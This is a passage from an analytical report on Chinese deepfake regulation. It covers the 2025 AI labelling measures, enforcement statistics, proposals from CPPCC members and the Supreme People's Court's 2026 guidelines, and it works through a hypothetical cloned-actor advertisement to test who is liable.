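The dates make it very unlikely that the proposals directly influenced the Measures. The CAC published a draft in September 2024 and took comments until 14 October, according to Xinhua's *China proposes new regulation on labeling AI-generated content* (2024). That draft already required explicit labels in downloaded files, and required platforms to provide labeling tools and remind users to disclose AI content. The CAC also put the draft standard out for comment, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's proposed AI labelling regulations*.

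The authorities issued the final standard on 28 February 2025, four days before the CPPCC session opened on 4 March. Its introduction cites the Labeling Measures, and its cover gives 1 September as the starting date. Officials had therefore settled on the Measures, and apparently on their timetable, before any member spoke. The four agencies dated the notice 7 March and released it on 14 March, according to an English translation of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Jin had spoken only two days before 7 March, and no 2025 proposal could have gone through review, referral and reply in that time.

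Earlier influence is harder to rule out. A CPPCC member could have filed a proposal at the March 2024 session or sent in comments that autumn, and either would have reached the CAC in time. No such proposal or comment has been found.

The best evidence that the proposals influenced the Measures is the CAC's own announcement. In it, the CAC said that society had widely called for faster dedicated legislation, stronger technical supervision and firmer platform responsibility, and that it had acted in response to public concern. Tohti had asked for almost exactly these things ten days earlier. But these are stock phrases in Chinese policy writing, and the CAC credited "society" rather than the CPPCC. The CAC could also have written the announcement after the session began, even though the rules were older, so the proposals may well have shaped how it presented the Measures without changing what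 was in them.

In an account of the Measures' origins a year later, Yu credits Party decisions, labelling requirements that go back to 2021, legal and technical experts, and the large platforms that tested the system. Yu does not mention the CPPCC or the NPC deputies' suggestions. This omission is weak evidence by itself, since a CAC official has obvious reasons to put the Party first, but Yu's account is consistent with the dates.

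The press coverage may have made the calls look more influential than they were. Cai's *China faces growing calls for compulsory labels on AI-generated content* reported in March 2025 that a People's Daily commentary had backed Li Dongsheng's labelling proposal as a "practical necessity". By then, compulsory labels had been on the CAC's agenda for at least six months. Public support from a deputy and the Party's main newspaper could still have helped the CAC, since platforms were about to bear the cost.

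### What an official reply looks like

A written reply to a CPPCC proposal would be better evidence, because the department handling it has to explain what it did. No department appears to have published one on deepfakes or AI labelling. The closest available document is the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0462号代表建议的答复*, dated 17 April 2026. It answers a suggestion from Liu Chen, a deputy to Shanghai's city people's congress, so it concerns neither the CPPCC nor the national legislature.

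Liu asked the city to deal with malicious uses of AI against businesses. Much of the regulator's reply is about customers who use AI to fake pictures of damaged goods and claim refunds. The regulator lists the Labeling Measures under "work already carried out", along with a 2025 campaign in which 15 platforms blocked or removed more than 820,000 items. It promises more monitoring, training for small merchants and guidance for platforms.

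The regulator marked the suggestion "adopted and solved", but in the same reply it concedes that detecting AI pictures is expensive and difficult, that accuracy needs to improve and that offenders escape detection with screenshots, photo editing and label-removal tools. A reply to Tohti could easily have listed the Measures as work already done and counted his proposal as a success in the same way, so the word "adopted" would not have reliably shown whether he had changed anything.

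### What the enforcement figures can and cannot show

Platforms have added many labels. Yu reported that in the first four months, services such as Doubao and DeepSeek labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content, while platforms such as Douyin and Weibo put notices on more than 220 million. People presumably never post most of what a chatbot writes for them, so the gap between the two numbers need not mean mass evasion. In a survey one month after the rules took effect, 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels and 60% found them useful for identifying AI content.

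According to Xinhua, researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University also found that users' scepticism towards unfamiliar content rose by nearly 40%, which is an improvement only if users are not also doubting genuine videos. In one cross-border investigation of AI-generated fake news, they found that the time needed to trace responsibility fell from an average of 72 hours to 12. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that the hidden labels may help investigators more than the visible ones help viewers.

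In February 2026, the CAC announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, TechNode reported. Yonnex Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, called this the first major enforcement action disclosed under the labelling rules. The offences included fabricating stories and incidents and impersonating public figures. The totals don't show how many of the items copied a real person's face or voice.

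It is also hard to judge whether 543,000 is a lot. People produced more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in China in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). That is roughly one removal for every 3,700 clips. The comparison is crude, because the removals may include text and pictures, and many of the clips were presumably labelled or never posted. The number of unlabelled fakes that stayed online would be more useful, but the CAC has not published it.

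Later totals are bigger but include more unrelated offences. In May 2026, *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing* (Li Hongyang, 2026) reported penalties against more than 98,000 accounts for failing to cite sources, label AI content or mark staged scenes as fiction. The AI examples included unlabelled videos of dogs cooking. In July, the Cyberspace Administration of China reported that platforms had corrected or added labels on short videos more than 1.275 million times in about two months. All the cases it described involved staged stories, such as actors posing as struggling delivery riders, and none mentioned AI.

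A separate campaign against AI misuse began in April 2026. Legal Daily's *整治AI应用乱象 专项行动已处置账号2.6万余个* (2026) reports that officials acted against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts in the first stage, which targeted poor labelling among other problems. The second stage came closer to Jin's complaint because it covered impersonation. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by September officials had removed 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts. Platforms had also expanded their databases of manipulated faces and cloned voices. A rising count could mean that regulators are working harder or that there are more fakes to find. It also leaves out any genuine posts that platforms deleted by mistake and doesn't measure whether fewer people lost money.

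A small test by China Newsweek gives a better idea of how viewers respond. It was part of an investigation, reprinted by a Zhejiang newspaper in March 2026, into "AI bosses", synthetic videos of rich, attentive older men who declare their love to the viewer. The magazine's reporters made three ten-second videos with commercial AI tools and posted them from a new account on a short-video platform. The account gained more than 500 followers in under 18 hours. The most popular video had 12,000 views and the others had more than 5,000. Many middle-aged and older women left comments or sent messages, and some gave their ages and birthdays. Nobody pointed out an error in one video, in which the man was supposed to take out a diamond ring but lifted only the diamond, leaving the band in the box.

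The reporters found that most "AI boss" videos on the platforms carried a label, usually a line of small print in the bottom left corner. They did not compare labelled videos with unlabelled ones, and they do not say whether their own three had a label. Some of the accounts led to matchmaking companies, one of which wanted 980 yuan (about $140) for a membership before it would put a woman in touch with the man in the video.

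The test cannot measure how well labels work, but neither possibility is encouraging. If the three videos had labels, hundreds of people followed the account anyway. If they didn't, the platform showed thousands of viewers unlabelled videos of synthetic men six months after the rules took effect.

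## The 2026 calls for stronger protection and the question of who is liable

### Xiao Xinguang and the extortion messages

The labeling rules had been in force for six months when the CPPCC met in March 2026, but labels do little to stop face-swap extortion. Around the time of the meeting, Xiao Xinguang, a CPPCC member and the chairman and chief architect of the cybersecurity company Antiy, told Global Times that two of his colleagues had received face-swap extortion messages at the same time in 2025 (Guo, *专访全国政协委员、安天科技肖新光*, 2026).

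Xiao and his colleagues looked into the messages and found that both targets had given interviews to the same television programme. He concluded that the gang follows news programmes, collects information on the people who appear, finds their contact details, makes the fakes and sends the demands, in what he called a highly standardised process. His reconstruction is plausible, but it rests on one incident, and Guo mentions no arrests that might confirm it.

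Unlike the victims of the scams that worried members in 2025, the target of extortion knows that the fake is a fake and pays, if at all, because other people might believe it. The usual advice to check who is calling does not help. Posting less online helps little, since Xiao said that one photo and a short voice clip are enough to make a convincing video, and people who appear on television for work cannot withhold those.

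Xiao also criticized how victims get fakes removed. He said most have to complain to a platform about each item and cannot ask it to protect their likeness and privacy in general. The platform has wide discretion over the outcome, and many people never learn that someone is impersonating them. His criticism applies more to celebrities than to his colleagues, who received their fakes as messages and may have had no public post to complain about.

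He wanted legislators, law enforcement and regulators to treat deepfakes as a matter of public safety, instead of leaving platforms to manage them as a technical risk. He did not say which agency should do what, so this proposal is hard to assess. His other suggestion was more concrete. He argued that China already has mature laws against the underlying crimes, so courts could use judicial interpretations and published cases to encourage heavier punishment when criminals use AI. That puts him closer to the officials who thought existing law was sufficient than to Enzat Tohti, who had asked for quick legislation a year earlier.

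Xiao made all these remarks in an interview. He may also have filed a proposal on deepfakes, but the interview gives no title or text for one. The only submission Guo names is a recommendation to build an "AI+" technology engine for national security, with security models built into products such as smart cars. Antiy could profit from such a programme. It has less to gain from his deepfake remarks, since longer prison sentences would not increase its software sales, although the "technical system" he wanted might.

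### Watermarks and other calls from 2026

The World of Chinese's *Two Sessions Proposals You Shouldn't Miss in 2026* (2026) reports that several "delegates" proposed indelible digital watermarks for all AI-generated content. Some of them may have been CPPCC members, because the magazine uses "delegates" for members of both the CPPCC and the National People's Congress (NPC). It names only Liu Xiaojing, an NPC deputy.

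Liu argued that permanent marks would protect original creators, show audiences what they are watching and help regulators trace content to its source. The proposal addresses a weakness in the 2025 measures, since a watermark in the picture itself can survive when someone strips out the metadata containing the hidden label.

"Indelible" is an overstatement, however, because determined users can damage a watermark by editing or re-filming the video, and people who run their own models need not add one. Tracing is the best of Liu's reasons for watermarks, since it can still help investigators if only some marks survive. If the extortionists Xiao described had used a commercial app, a watermark might have led the police to their account. The heavier penalties Xiao proposed would matter only after the police had identified the offenders.

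The closest CPPCC proposal in the magazine's round-up concerns real footage. Xu Lijin, a director of a robotics company in Anhui province, proposed that recording devices such as AI glasses show when they are filming and that secret filming in private spaces become a separate crime.

Johnny Ng, a Hong Kong lawmaker and CPPCC member, is a doubtful addition to the 2026 list. An undated report by Lum for Hong Kong's The Standard describes his planned proposal on cross-border telecom scams but does not link it to AI or deepfakes. Ng wanted closer judicial cooperation to recover stolen money and compulsory compensation when companies leak personal data. Both could help victims of face-swap fraud, since scammers need contact details whatever tools they use. Ng's separate proposal on AI was to use more of it to support the economy.

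### The Supreme People's Court guidelines

On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidelines for AI disputes, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026). Their 24 articles cover topics ranging from deepfakes to self-driving cars. In *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, Zhao classes them as a judicial policy document, which guides courts in applying existing law and creates no new law. They also rank below a formal judicial interpretation, which Xiao had suggested among other measures.

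The court had begun the work before Xiao's remarks, setting up a drafting group in 2025, according to People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026). *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, by the lawyer Barbara Li (2026), reports that the court announced at the 2026 Two Sessions that it would draft more judicial policies on AI, including on the originality of AI content and the legality of training data. The guidelines left the main copyright questions on both subjects open because opinion was too divided, but the court found it easier to agree on deepfakes.

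Under Article 4, anyone who uses AI to turn a person's name or likeness into a recognisable digital figure, and uses or publishes it without consent, infringes that person's rights. The same applies to anyone who trains a model on a person's voice without consent and produces a recognisable imitation. Both rules allow exceptions only where another law provides for them, so labelling the copy does not excuse it. If someone makes the figure or voice misbehave or tell lies that lower a person's standing, that person can also sue for damage to reputation. The court added protection for the dead, whose close relatives can sue over unauthorised copies.

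The rule on voices follows the Beijing Internet Court's decision for the voice-over artist whose voice appeared in online audiobooks. That ruling, in April 2024, was the country's first on AI-generated voices, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). Article 4 therefore mainly calls for courts elsewhere to do what the Beijing court did with the Civil Code alone. This is still useful because, as Zhao points out, Chinese courts have sometimes reached different results in AI cases.

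The article refers to using a voice as "training" material, but some tools can imitate a voice from a short sample without training a new model on it. A defendant might argue that the rule does not cover such tools. The argument would probably fail, because the Civil Code protects voices however someone copies them.

Article 3 makes fault the general standard for liability. Unless a law provides otherwise, victims must normally show that the person or company they are suing did something wrong. In deciding fault, judges should consider how well a user could foresee and control the harm, what a developer or provider did to prevent it, and what was technically possible.

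### A cloned actor in an advertisement

Suppose a supplement seller uses a commercial app to clone a well-known actor's face and voice, makes a clip of the "actor" recommending the pills, and posts it on a short-video platform. Four parties could be liable, although one person may fill more than one role.

The seller's liability is the clearest. Using the actor's face and voice without consent infringes his rights, and deceiving buyers may also be a crime. Buyers have their own claim. Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination* notes that the court promised to support punitive damages for fraudulent AI endorsements. China's consumer protection law generally sets these at three times the price, with a minimum of 500 yuan (about $70), so someone who paid 99 yuan for a bottle could claim 500 yuan on top of a refund. That is hardly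 worth a lawsuit for one buyer, but hundreds of claims could hurt a seller whom the buyers can find. A woman who sends money to a fake Jin Dong because she thinks they are in love has not bought anything, so she would have to rely on the ordinary law of fraud.

The seller may have paid a freelancer to make the clip. Article 7 makes users liable if they maliciously prompt an AI system to generate infringing content that harms someone. A freelancer who uploaded the actor's photograph could hardly deny knowing whose face it was, but could say that the seller claimed to have permission. In *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源*, Liu and Ma (2025) argue that users normally have a duty to label AI content and check the results, and that professionals whose use carries high risks should do more. By that standard, someone who makes advertisements for a living should ask to see the actor's permission.

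The company behind the app is in a better position. Under Article 7, it becomes liable if the actor notifies it and it fails to take timely measures, such as ceasing to generate the infringing content or blocking the prompts that produce it. The notice must include preliminary evidence and the actor's real identity. But the actor first has to work out which app made the clip. Unless the seller has removed the hidden label, it should name the company.

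Xu (2024) had argued in *论通知规则在生成式人工智能侵权中的适用* that people other than the rights holder should be able to give this notice. The court took the narrower view, so a fan who reports a fake cannot trigger the company's liability under Article 7. This matters if, as Xiao said, many people do not know that someone is impersonating them.

Even a company that ignores a valid notice might not pay much. In *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* (2025), Xu argues that AI providers should pay modest damages, because they are merely negligent and their output often reaches few people. Xu would also exclude harm that arises later when others use or spread the content. This makes sense for a chatbot that defames somebody to a single user, but less so for a video app, whose customers often make clips to publish them.

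The platform did not make the advertisement, but it may be liable for leaving it up. Under Article 1195 of the Civil Code, the "notice and removal" rule, a platform that ignores a valid notice shares liability for the additional harm. Under Article 1197, it is also liable if it knew or should have known about the infringement and did nothing. The actor could more easily argue that the platform knew or should have known about infringement in a paid advertisement it had reviewed than in one clip among millions. The platform also has a separate duty to check the file for AI labels.

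The guidelines also make it easier to sue companies that hold the evidence. If a party refuses without good reason to hand over records, the court may accept the other side's claim that the records would have harmed that party's case, according to the Beijing News commentary *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026). Lei Jun had asked for better evidence rules in 2025. This rule should help people suing a platform or an AI company, but not those harmed by an anonymous seller who will not be in court.

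### Stopping a fake before judgment

A lawsuit may take months, and by then the advertisement has already had its effect. Article 8 therefore explains how victims can seek an injunction, a court order to stop the infringement before the main case ends. They must provide evidence of the infringement and show that waiting would cause harm that is hard to repair. The court's example is someone whose face appears in an AI fake used to spread sexual rumours.

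China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) reports that a judge can direct the order at the user, the platform or the AI provider. This is the most useful part for victims of anonymous fakes, because a platform can remove a clip even if nobody knows who posted it. It could also help people like Xiao's colleagues if the extortionists published the material as threatened.

Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, told CCTV's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that the Civil Code already provided for such injunctions and that the guidelines limit them to what is necessary. The actor in the supplement advertisement might find one harder to get than the victim of a sexual fake would. Money can make up for a lost endorsement fee, so the actor would have to show that the clip was doing lasting damage to their reputation. An injunction under Article 8 protects the actor's personal rights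 but not those of the buyers, who are also losing money.

### Liability after notice or a duty to prevent harm

An AI company under a notice rule can wait for a complaint before acting, while one under a duty to prevent harm must take precautions even if nobody complains. China has elements of both. Article 4 of the 2023 interim measures on generative AI forbids generating harmful false information and other illegal content, and regulators can punish a company for breaking the measures without waiting for a victim to give notice. But a victim who wants compensation from the company will usually have to give notice first.

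Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, made the best case for this. Zhou said a model's output depends on its training data, its parameters and the user's prompt, so a provider cannot foresee every request or review such a huge volume of output. Once the provider receives a notice, it knows what to look for and can reasonably act. The Beijing News commentary adds that strict liability would probably crush small developers and open-source projects before it hurt the big companies. Shen said the fear of holding back innovation had been the most disputed issue in the drafting.

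Xin and Wang (2026), in *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?*, argue for acting earlier. Removing a fake from one platform leaves the copies that people have already edited or moved elsewhere. Detection tools look for known flaws, which disappear as models improve, and suspects hide by changing servers and using anonymous accounts. Xin and Wang want safeguards in the training and design of AI systems, limits on the spread of risky content, and quicker remedies afterwards. They also warn that smaller companies may skip safety measures to win customers. This is a good answer to the worry about burdening small developers, because fraudsters could turn to the tools of any companies that were exempt.

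Zhou's argument is much stronger for a general chatbot than for a face-swap app. A chatbot company cannot know which of a billion people a user will ask about, but a face-swap app receives a picture of a particular face, and its maker knows that the user wants to copy it. The 2022 rules already require such apps to prompt users to obtain the person's consent. The next step would be to make the apps verify that consent, for example by asking the person to record a short statement on camera. This would inconvenience film-makers and parodists, and it would not stop anyone who runs a model at home, but it seems worth the trouble because it would block the cheapest way of making the supplement advertisement.

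Article 3 may already give victims a way to argue for this, since judges must consider what a provider did to prevent harm and what was technically possible. A provider whose app never checked consent could be at fault before anyone complained. But judges may be reluctant to go that far, because the heading of Article 7 calls for them to be "prudent" about holding AI providers liable. The court's adjudication committee sounded less cautious. According to People's Court Daily, it wanted judges to curb companies' pursuit of profit and push them to take more responsibility for the safety of their products.

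A reasonable compromise would let an actor who has reported one fake ask the platform to check new advertisements that use the same face, instead of reporting each copy. This would address Xiao's complaint about item-by-item removal without requiring the platform to judge every video. Xu proposes a similar duty for AI providers. After a notice, they would have to prevent the harmful content from being generated again, but only for a limited time and as far as their technology allows. A permanent block could also affect news reports and genuine clips of the actor.

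### The draft rules

Two sets of draft rules from 2026 could add to these duties. One covers digital humans, the computer-generated figures that present videos or sell goods. Its status is unconfirmed, so the advertisement is better judged by the rules already in force. The Deep Synthesis Provisions may already cover AI dubbing and virtual-idol apps, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026).

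The other is a draft law on cyberbullying, which the CAC released on 29 July 2026. Platforms would have to trace and report the risk of bullying content made or spread with AI, and block and remove that content. They could be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), have their sites closed or lose their licences, according to The News International's *China proposes new cyberbullying law to combat AI-generated abuse* (2026). Public comments closed on 28 August, and no adoption date has been confirmed.

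The draft comes closer to a duty to prevent harm than the court's guidelines do, and it has the clear penalties that the Labeling Measures lack. But because it is about abuse, it probably doesn't cover an AI clone of an actor recommending supplements. It could cover a sexual deepfake that someone spreads to humiliate a colleague, and perhaps the material that Xiao's extortionists threatened to use. It also raises the risk of over-deletion again, since a powerful target could call harsh but truthful criticism bullying.
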